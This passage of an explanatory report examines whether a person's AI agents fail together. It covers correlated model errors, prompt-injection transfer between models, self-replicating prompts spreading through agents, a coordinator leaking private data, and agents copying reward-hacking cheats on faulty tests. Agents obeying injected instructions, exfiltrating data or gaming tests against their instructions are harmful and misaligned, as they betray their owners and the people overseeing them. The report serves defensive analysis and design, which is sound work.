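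The harm could still have been large. Owners may not connect a stolen password with an add-on they installed a month earlier, and those who do have nowhere obvious to report it. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents, modelled partly on the confidential system American pilots use to report near misses. They doubt companies would volunteer their most embarrassing cases, and want governments to require disclosure of severe ones. The European Union already requires some of these reports, but much of what companies submit will be available only to regulators.

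A survey could give a first estimate sooner. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of the addresses it found and traced 98.6 per cent of them to cloud and hosting companies, which could pass a questionnaire on to their customers. If 1,000 randomly chosen owners answered and none had lost money or an account, the true rate would very probably be below 0.3 per cent. That would mean at most about 400 victims, even if each of the 135,000 copies counted in February had a different owner. If 50 of the 1,000 had lost money or an account, the estimate on the same assumption would be nearly 7,000 victims.

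## Whether separate agents built on the same model fail separately

Dividing accounts among several agents protects the owner only if the agents fail at different times. Agents built on the same model have the same weaknesses, and even models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. How much this matters depends on what share of failures affect all of a person's agents at once, which nobody has measured for personal agents.

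### Programs written apart

Aircraft carry backup parts because two parts seldom break at the same moment. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed doing the same with software. Several teams independently write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a million runs.

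Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million more. Six versions never failed on the million tests, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

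The students had instructions not to discuss the work, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can form a straight-line angle in two ways. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

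Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Its designers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused the critics of inaccuracy. The original paper drew a fairly cautious conclusion, that separate versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts. It covered only one short program, and most of the people who wrote the versions had less than a year of work experience. No test made more than eight of the 27 versions fail, so a system that fails only when every version fails would have passed all million tests.

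The evidence on operating systems is more encouraging, at least for systems with little code in common. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 18 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for 11 operating systems and found few common flaws in several of the pairings. Where systems share no flaw, an attacker needs a separate unknown flaw for each, and somebody may repair the first before the attacker finds the last. The database doesn't show whether one attack would work on every system that has the same flaw. Garcia and colleagues assumed that it would, so diversity may help more than their counts suggest.

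Products from different vendors can share the same core. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues examined more than 2,500 flaws in six server operating systems in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (2019). On average, 40 per cent of the flaws in Ubuntu, Red Hat and Novell's SUSE were in the Linux kernel, which all three use in different versions. Two agent frameworks that call the same model are in a similar position, because a flaw in the model could affect both.

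### AI agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's task to five coding agents running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

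Using a different agent helped only a little. Where both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed exactly the same tests in 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent and 55 per cent of pairs from different agents.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 came from a single bad program, which the other two could outvote. Voting couldn't remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three failed 419 times. The 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests made no mistakes in the next million, so using only those would have worked at least as well as mixing programs from several agents, though nobody could have known beforehand which agent's programs would do best.

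In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, compared with 27 per cent for three programs from the same model.

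Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. This suggests that a provider may not be able to make its agents fail separately by wording their standing instructions differently, although writing code is a different task from resisting a stranger's instructions.

### The same wrong answers

Models also give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions more often than chance predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

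Models from the same company agreed more, but models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If each employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these shared rejections were mistakes.

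Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

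Forecasts don't have that problem, because a model can give any probability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among people, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If three equally good forecasters make independent errors, averaging their forecasts cuts the squared error by two-thirds. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging cuts it by about 15 per cent.

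### Whether better models agree more

Good models agree often simply because they are often right, so a fair comparison has to remove that effect. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. They are both right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

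(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two such models that agreed 91 per cent of the time would score 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency after controlling for company and model design.

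Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found it in share trading too. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed each model's usual response to the gap between a share's price and its true value. What remained was correlated between models, more so for capable ones, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. If N models each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

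(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In this experiment the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so an unlimited number of such models would do little better than two independent ones. But the experiment had only seven models, or 21 pairs, which is weak evidence for a general trend.

Nogueira and colleagues found, by contrast, that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models in programming tests. Some pairs of weak models were about three times as correlated as the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The results may differ because there are more ways to get a program wrong than a multiple-choice question. But programs from the same strong model still failed on the same tests, and most people who divide their accounts among agents within one product will have agents built on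 the same strong model.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

Studies of attacks are closer to what an owner needs to know than studies of wrong answers, because a wrong answer doesn't mean an attacker has taken over the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

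Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

| Model the attack had first beaten | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5; over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5; 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

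An attack that works against a strong model usually has a good chance of working against a weak one, but the reverse is seldom true. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. When an attack hijacked GPT-5 on a task, other models were also hijacked on that task 82.5 per cent of the time on average.

An attack that has beaten a model can fail when repeated on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the Claude or GPT model each had first beaten, at least half succeeded. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have worked about as often on some rival models as they would have on Opus again. But only 44 per cent of them worked on the most resistant model in that rerun, so at most 44 per cent can have worked on every model.

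The competition was easier for attackers than real life in some ways. Participants saw the whole conversation before they attacked, and they could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Newer models have replaced many of those tested.

Similar models tend to have similar weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found this within model families, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) studied jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, in 20 models whose weights are public. The more similarly two models represented text internally, the more predictably a strong attack on one worked on the other.

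### Four agents and the common-cause share

The common-cause share, s, is the fraction of an agent's failures that affect all of a person's agents at once. The agents fail independently if s is 0 and always fail together if s is 1. For two agents with a small risk of failure, s almost equals the correlation ρ between their losses.

Suppose a person has four accounts, each with its own agent, and each agent's chance of failing in a year, p, is 2 per cent.

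1. A common event takes all four agents with probability sp.
2. Each agent also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − s)p.
3. The chance of losing all four is sp + (1 − sp)[(1 − s)p]⁴.
4. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − sp)[1 − (1 − s)p]⁴.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all four accounts | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One agent holds everything | 2% | 2% |
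| Four agents, s = 0 | 0.000016% | 7.8% |
| Four agents, s = 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Four agents, s = 0.5 | 1% | 4.9% |

Even a small common-cause share, s, removes most of the benefit of independence. Raising s from 0 to 0.1 makes losing all four accounts about 12,500 times more likely. The risk is still only a tenth of what it is with a single agent, so dividing the accounts remains worthwhile for someone who mainly fears losing everything.

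The chance of losing everything is close to s times p, however many agents there are. When s is 0.1, the chance is 0.23 per cent with two agents and 0.2 per cent with ten. The second agent therefore provides nearly all the protection against total loss, though further agents reduce how much the owner loses when only one fails.

The table also gives a rough answer to Schneier's worry that people guard several systems worse than one. With s at 0.1, each of the four agents would have to be ten times as likely to fail as the single agent before total loss became as likely as it is with one agent. With s at 0.5, each would have to be only twice as likely to fail.

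Choosing different models can both lower s and raise p. Suppose four agents on the same strong model have an s of 0.5. The owner moves three of them to weaker models, which doubles those agents' risk from 2 to 4 per cent but cuts the chance of a common event, and so of losing everything, from 1 to 0.2 per cent. The chance of losing something rises from 4.9 to 12.7 per cent. Moving to a weaker model may more than double the risk. In the competition's reruns, 2.5 per cent of the attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B.

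For the same reason, better models can be safer even if their failures are more correlated. If p falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent while s rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of losing everything halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent.

### Risk from each agent or from each channel

The table assumes that each agent carries its own risk, so an owner with four agents faces that risk four times. This assumption fits dangers such as a mistake in setting up an agent or the theft of its stored logins. Under it, as in the earlier example with two accounts, dividing the accounts among separate agents makes it less likely that the owner loses all of them and more likely that the owner loses at least one. The average loss stays the same, here 0.08 accounts a year.

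Prompt injection is different because it arrives through a channel, such as email, text messages or shared files. Moving all four accounts to one agent doesn't reduce the number of channels strangers can use to reach it. If each of four channels has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of delivering a successful attack, a single agent that reads all four has about a 7.8 per cent chance a year of being compromised, and the owner would then lose all four accounts.

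Four agents with one channel each have the same 7.8 per cent chance of at least one compromise as a single agent with all four channels, but the owner usually loses one account instead of four. The average loss drops from 0.31 accounts a year to 0.08. If a tenth of each channel's attacks hit all four at once, the chance of losing every account is 7.2 per cent with one agent and 0.2 per cent with four. Dividing the accounts makes total loss 36 times less likely in this case, compared with ten times when the risk comes from each agent rather than each channel. The chance of losing at least one account is 7.2 per cent with either arrangement.

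Much of the disagreement between people who favour one agent and people who favour several may come down to this assumption. One agent appeals to people who worry mainly about setup mistakes and stolen logins, because four agents would give them four things to guard. People who worry mainly about hostile emails have the same four channels to guard in either case, and would rather not connect all of them to the bank account.

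In practice, some channels are more dangerous than others. Suppose the yearly risk is 6 per cent from email, 1.5 per cent from messages, 0.4 per cent from files and 0.1 per cent from the bank's own pages. A single agent handling all four exposes the bank account to a 7.9 per cent risk. Giving the bank account its own agent reduces that to 0.1 per cent, provided the other agents pass nothing harmful to it. Splitting the remaining work among more agents protects the other accounts from each other but doesn't lower the bank account's risk any further.

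### Which separations lower the common-cause share

| What each agent has separately | Common cause this removes | Common cause that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Theft of one store opens every account | One account can reset the password of another |
| Memory | One false memory misleads every agent | The same false text reaches each agent |
| Framework | One bug or unsafe default setting affects every agent | Both frameworks use the same add-on or model |
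| Provider | One outage, closed user account or break-in stops every agent | Both providers rent servers from the same cloud company |
| Model | An attack that works on only one model affects every agent | Attacks that also work on other models |

Someone who sets up four agents with one provider can usually separate only their credentials and memory, and only if the product allows it. Giving each agent a different provider is difficult. Trout and colleagues report that most deployments use models from just three companies, so a person who chooses only from those three must use at least one of them for more than one agent.

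Two agents with the same weakness fail together only if the attack reaches both. An email that hijacks the email agent can leave a bank agent on the same model unaffected if the bank agent never reads text from strangers.

A made-up example shows how this affects what to separate first. Suppose 20 per cent of an agent's failures come from theft of a credential store that all four agents use, 60 per cent from prompt injection, and the rest from separate causes. One successful injection in ten also reaches the other three agents. It works on all three 80 per cent of the time if the agents run the same model, and 40 per cent if they run different ones.

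The shared store then adds 0.2 to s, and injection adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.05. Giving each agent its own credentials cuts s from about 0.25 to 0.05. Running the agents on different models as well lowers it only to about 0.02. But if every injection reached all four agents, injection alone would add 0.48 with one model and 0.24 with several, so the choice of models would matter much more.

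Agents that have nothing else in common may still read the same false information. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave every trading agent commentary that wrongly called a share overpriced. When the agents made up the whole market, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Similarly, a forged notice that a bank has changed its account details could mislead a person's email agent and bank agent if it reached both.

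### How to measure it

It is almost impossible to confirm that agents fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must hardly ever fail. Likewise, to be reasonably sure that the true figure was no higher than the 0.000016 per cent in the table, researchers would have to follow about 19 million people, each with four agents, for a year without seeing a single total loss.

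A value of s near 0.1 is much easier to detect. If 10,000 people used four agents each, about 200 of their email agents would fail in a year at the 2 per cent rate. If investigators found that 20 of those people's other three agents had all failed in the same incident, s would probably lie between 0.07 and 0.15. Investigators should also record incidents that affected two or three agents, which the simple model leaves out. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of the shared failures involved between two and four of the 27 programs.

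Researchers could get an earlier estimate for prompt injection from laboratory tests. They would take attacks that had succeeded against one agent and send them through realistic channels to four agents, first with everything shared and then with one layer separated at a time. Repeating each attack on the original agent would show how much of the difference was due to chance. The tests should also include attacks designed for the divided arrangement, since Cheng and Tsao's test of two OpenClaw agents had none.

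Neither study would provide much evidence about a rare flaw in the product itself. A flaw that struck all users at once, on average once in 50 years, would account for the whole 2 per cent yearly risk, but 10,000 people followed for one year would most likely report no failures.

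## What passes from one agent to another

Two agents with different models, logins and providers can still fail together if one passes its compromise to the other. Contagion is the spread of a compromise or bad behaviour from one agent to another. A common cause strikes all the agents at once, but contagion takes time, so someone who cuts the connection early can still protect the agents it hasn't reached.

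One person's agents may exchange tasks, results and files, or read the same memory. Different people's agents can reach each other through email, shared documents and group chats. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenClaw agents receive messages through WhatsApp and Telegram. A model may wrongly obey a message from another agent, just as it may obey a stranger's email.

### Prompts that copy themselves

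In 2024 Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, a prompt that spread through a simulated company email system in which every email program had a language model attached. It extracted confidential data as it spread, according to *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025). Its success depended on the model and on how the email program looked up old messages.

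In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on unmodified OpenClaw agents in a closed network, with 2,250 trials across five models. A trial counted as a success only if the harmful text took hold in a second agent's settings, ran after a restart and went out again in that agent's later messages. The attack succeeded in 63 per cent of trials, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5. They also let the text travel through chains of up to five agents, using MiniMax-M2.5.

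| Route between agents | Success rate, all five models | Chance of passing each further step | Average length of chain (at most 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Add-on | 82% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 |

Direct messages did worst over long chains because each model reworded the text a little, which made it less effective. A web page or add-on stays the same however many agents pass it along. Once the text was in an agent's settings, no agent removed it in 90 tests with five restarts each.

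An email agent without dangerous powers can still infect an agent that has them. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the agents from running unapproved commands, the harmful commands never ran, but the text still infected the agents 75 per cent of the time, and they passed it on 70 per cent of the time. Running the agents in a sandbox that discarded changes to their settings cut the rates of infection, transmission and command execution to zero. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had that sandbox turned on, though many were templates or old backups.

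These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The agents had up to three attempts of eight turns each to persuade a newcomer, with no other conversation going on and no owner watching. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied agents that persuade each other in ordinary conversation. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written to their files. The texts they passed on ranged from a harmless advertisement to an instruction to delete the user's files. An agent with such a text in its standing instructions passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings. If the text was in another file, the rate fell to 17 per cent, mostly because the agent never brought it up.

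At a rate of 55 per cent, a text keeps spreading if each agent meets about two others. The rate varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate also depended on the kind of harm. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeatedly tried and failed to make a text that stole secrets spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, though the text had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

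Agents that had work to do also spread the texts less, because their tasks distracted them. This is somewhat reassuring, since personal agents usually have tasks. In a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, text alone didn't spread at all. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts, but none was very successful.

The two studies had different results on warnings. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the strictest written rules only cut the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. The studies used different models, which may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' attack text also often ended up in the same settings file as the rule against it, and the model had no way to distinguish which of the two the owner had written.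 A warning takes so little effort that it is worth adding, but the owner's rules should be kept where the agent can't edit them.

### What a coordinator can put back together

A coordinator can undo the separation between specialist agents by asking one for private data and another to send it to a stranger.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system with a coordinator, an agent that searched a staff database and an agent that sent email. Only privileged users could get data from the private part of the database. An attacker who could write to the public part left some text there. Later, a privileged user asked a routine question, such as which department Mark worked in. The database agent read the attacker's text and fetched employees' social security numbers, and the coordinator had the email agent send them to the attacker.

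The access controls worked throughout, since the person asking was entitled to see the private data. Neither specialist could have leaked it alone. Four of the five models tested fell for at least one version of the attack, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell for none. There were 20 versions and 3,000 runs per model, so falling for at least one version is a low bar and doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

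Triedman and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded on three frameworks for coordinating agents, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using models from 2024. When the user asked the agents to open a malicious web page, the attacker's program ran between 45 and 64 per cent of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. Older prompt injections succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time on the same systems. On CrewAI with GPT-4o, a web page caused the agents to send the user's personal details to an outsider in 27 per cent of runs.

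The attacks that worked went through the agents' reports to each other. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, such as a file's contents, from the status reports, error messages and progress updates that a coordinator uses to decide what to do next. A false error report from a specialist agent can make an attacker's request look like a sensible next step. This could happen even when one agent behaved safely. In one run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program, so another agent wrote it, with a comment that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it.

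### Bad habits without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other when nobody is attacking them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating, with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricking the test and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

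In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the other agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when the honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spread depended heavily on the task.

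Nobody controlled which agents had cheating neighbours after the first round, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments in which Vaid changed only what an agent saw. Those experiments also found large effects. When a team's shared record included one cheat that the system had accepted, cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

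The study shows that a model that follows a rule when tested alone may break it after seeing others do so, which matters for security when the rule is a safeguard. The 44 per cent is not an estimate of how often a hijacked email agent would take over a bank agent, because no agent in the study was hijacked and none had anyone's passwords. The cheat also helped the agents that copied it by getting their work past a test they couldn't pass honestly, whereas an attacker's instruction usually has nothing to do with the agent's task.

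Suppose a person's agents share an activity log, and all have instructions to ask before spending money. If the log shows that one agent paid without asking and the payment went through, the others might start doing the same. Vaid didn't test anything like this, but the results suggest some precautions. Agents could write to the log without reading each other's entries. Starting each task with a fresh agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

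Marking a shortcut as wrong may not stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

Agents don't copy each other in every setting. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee that repeated a classic experiment on herding in financial markets, using language models instead of professionals. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models copied more when they were told to maximise profit and copying was profitable.

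### When an outbreak takes off

Whether contagion stays small depends mainly on one number, b, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If an agent is in contact with 20 others and has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each, b is 2. Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.7 applies a standard result about random networks to agents. If b is below 1, each generation of the outbreak is smaller than the last and it dies out. If b is above 1, an outbreak can reach a fixed share of the whole population, S, which solves

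S = 1 − e^(−bS).

The equation comes from asking which agents escape:

1. In a large outbreak, a share S of all agents is compromised.
2. An agent therefore has, on average, bS connections through which a compromised agent would infect it.
3. If connections are random, the chance of having none is e^(−bS).
4. The agents with none are the ones that escape, so 1 − S = e^(−bS).

| b | Size of an outbreak from one start |
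|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2 agents on average |
| 0.9 | About 10 agents on average |
| 1.2 | 31% of all agents, if it takes off |
| 1.6 | 64%, if it takes off |
| 2 | 80%, if it takes off |
| 3 | 94%, if it takes off |

Even when b is above 1, an outbreak may die out early because the first few agents happen to infect no others. The probability that an outbreak takes off is also S, so when b is 2, about one in five dies out early.

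Small changes in b matter most when b is near 1. Cutting b from 3 to 2 still leaves most agents compromised, while cutting it from 1.2 to 0.9 prevents a large outbreak. b falls when owners approve each outgoing message, or when a provider blocks a suspicious message everywhere after seeing a few copies.

Another remedy is to divide the agents into groups that can't reach each other. If b is 2 and there are four equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one group can reach 80 per cent of that group, which is 20 per cent of all agents. Nagaraj and Lee simulated this with 4,000 agents and got almost exactly the predicted figures.

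The 20 per cent cap holds only if an outbreak starts in one place. An attacker who starts in all four groups can again reach 80 per cent of the agents, and anyone able to email one stranger's agent can usually email a million of them. Isolating groups therefore protects better against an accident, such as one agent's bad habit, than against a determined attacker.

The theorem is also about very large populations with random connections. Some people have far more contacts than others, and an agent with thousands of contacts could start a large outbreak even if the average agent couldn't.

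Nobody knows b for personal agents. If each OpenClaw agent met five others and infected them at Zhang and colleagues' overall rate of 63 per cent, b would be about 3.2 and an outbreak could reach 95 per cent of agents. At a rate of 3 per cent, b would be 0.15 and a typical outbreak would end after one or two agents. The failed attempts on Moltbook suggest that b was below 1 there. But b counts every infection an agent causes before someone cleans it up, so it grows the longer a compromise goes unnoticed.

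### Agents that persuade each other

Theorem 2.7 treats contagion as technical, such as a stolen login that opens another agent's tools. Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.21 adds persuasion. A compromised agent sends another agent a request that looks authorised, and the second agent carries it out with its own legitimate permissions, even if nothing in its software is broken.

Infections from the two routes add together. Suppose each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared logins and tools and another 0.4 through persuasion. An outbreak using either route alone would die out, but together they give a b of 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of agents. A provider that had checked only the technical route would have thought its agents were safe. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the compromise by both routes. If it could only persuade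 others, a large outbreak would require one of the two numbers to exceed 1 by itself.

Groups also have to block both routes. A provider might separate its customers' logins into isolated groups but let all the agents message each other. If persuasion alone then gives a b of 1.6, an outbreak can reach at least 64 per cent of agents, however many groups there are.

Using different models may do little to protect against persuasive messages. An attack that exploits a programming error often fails on software without that error, but a persuasive message exploits the agent's task. A notice that the plumber has changed banks could fool any agent whose job is to pay the plumber. Nagaraj and Lee leave open how well such messages transfer between models. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, harmful instructions developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, but not on Claude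 Sonnet 4.6.

Models that resist persuasion limit the spread, and using a variety of models helps only if some of them resist. Suppose b is 2, so each compromised agent infects two others on average, and half the agents move to a model that never gives in. Each compromised agent then infects only one other on average, and a large outbreak no longer develops. If that half moves instead to a different model that the same message persuades just as easily, b stays at 2.

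Persuasion also weakens one remedy in Theorem 2.11, which was to reduce the share of agents exposed to a shock. If 10 per cent of agents are exposed and each persuades an average of 0.5 others into the same position, about 18 per cent end up exposed. If each persuades an average of 2 others, at least 80 per cent end up exposed, however few were exposed at first.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest two changes to the agents themselves. An agent should be able to tell its owner's instructions from text that came through another agent, and a request from another agent should never carry the owner's authority. A bank agent designed this way would pay a new recipient if the owner asked, but not if the email agent asked.

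### Four agents with and without a coordinator

Theorem 2.7 is about large populations, so it doesn't apply to one person's four agents, but the outcomes are few enough to work out directly. Suppose a person has separate agents for email, bank, messages and files, and a coordinator with no logins of its own. An attacker takes over one of the four and can reach the other three only through the coordinator. Assume that the attacker misleads the coordinator half the time, roughly the success rate of Triedman and colleagues' attacks, and that a misled coordinator gets each of the other three to do what the attacker wants 80 per cent of the time.

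1. The chance that all three of the other agents comply with a misled coordinator is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.
2. The chance that one compromise reaches all the rest is half of that, about 26 per cent.
3. On average, one compromise reaches 0.5 × 3 × 0.8, or 1.2, of the other agents.

If the three agents run the same model and always respond alike, the chance of reaching all of them rises to 40 per cent.

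Now suppose that the coordinator accepts only fixed fields that ordinary software has checked, and that this cuts the chance of misleading it from 50 to 5 per cent. A compromise of one agent then spreads to all the others 2.6 per cent of the time. If the four agents never communicate, a compromise can't spread this way, though the attacker may still be able to reset passwords by email.

The next table combines these figures with the earlier assumption that each of four channels has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of delivering a successful attack.

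| Arrangement | Chance of losing all four accounts in a year | Average number of accounts lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 7.8% | 0.31 |
| Four agents, coordinator accepts free text | 2.0% | 0.17 |
| Four agents, coordinator accepts checked fields | 0.2% | 0.09 |
| Four agents that never communicate | 0.000016% | 0.08 |

In this example, even a careless coordinator leaves the owner better off than a single agent would, because the attacker has to get past the coordinator. Checked fields bring the average loss close to that of agents that never communicate. The chance of losing everything is still far higher than with those agents, but at 0.2 per cent it is probably no greater than the chance of losing everything to a cause the agents share.

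The 50 per cent figure is the least certain. If attacks succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time, as in Cheng and Tsao's test of two OpenClaw agents, the chance of losing all four accounts with a free-text coordinator would be about 0.01 per cent. But Cheng and Tsao used attacks written to beat a single agent, while Triedman and colleagues wrote theirs for coordinated agents. An attacker who knows that many people use a coordinator would also write attacks for coordinated agents, though newer models may resist them better than those of 2024.

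If the agents never communicate, the owner has to carry information between them. This is safe if the owner types in an amount and picks a known payee. But if the owner pastes a stranger's whole email into the bank agent's window, the agent receives the stranger's text as if it came from the owner, which is worse than receiving it from a coordinator.

Many of the exchanges in a household could take a fixed form.

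| Exchange | What the receiving agent could accept |
|---|---|
| A bill, from email to bank | A payee from the owner's list, an amount below a limit and a due date |
| A question about money, from the coordinator to the bank agent | "Is there enough to pay this bill?", answered yes or no |
| An appointment, from messages to the coordinator | A date, a time and a name from the owner's contacts |
| A request for a file | The number of a file in a folder the owner has opened for sharing |
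| A status report, from any agent to the coordinator | "Done", "failed" or "needs the owner", with an error code from a fixed list |

Status reports should probably come first, because Triedman and colleagues' attacks depended on them and they can be short without losing much. Often no agent needs to write one. For example, the bank's own software can report directly whether a payment went through. The yes-or-no answer about money also limits the damage if the coordinator is hijacked, since it could learn whether the owner can afford a bill but not see the bank statements.

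A forged amount below the limit would still pass these checks, and so would a false appointment.

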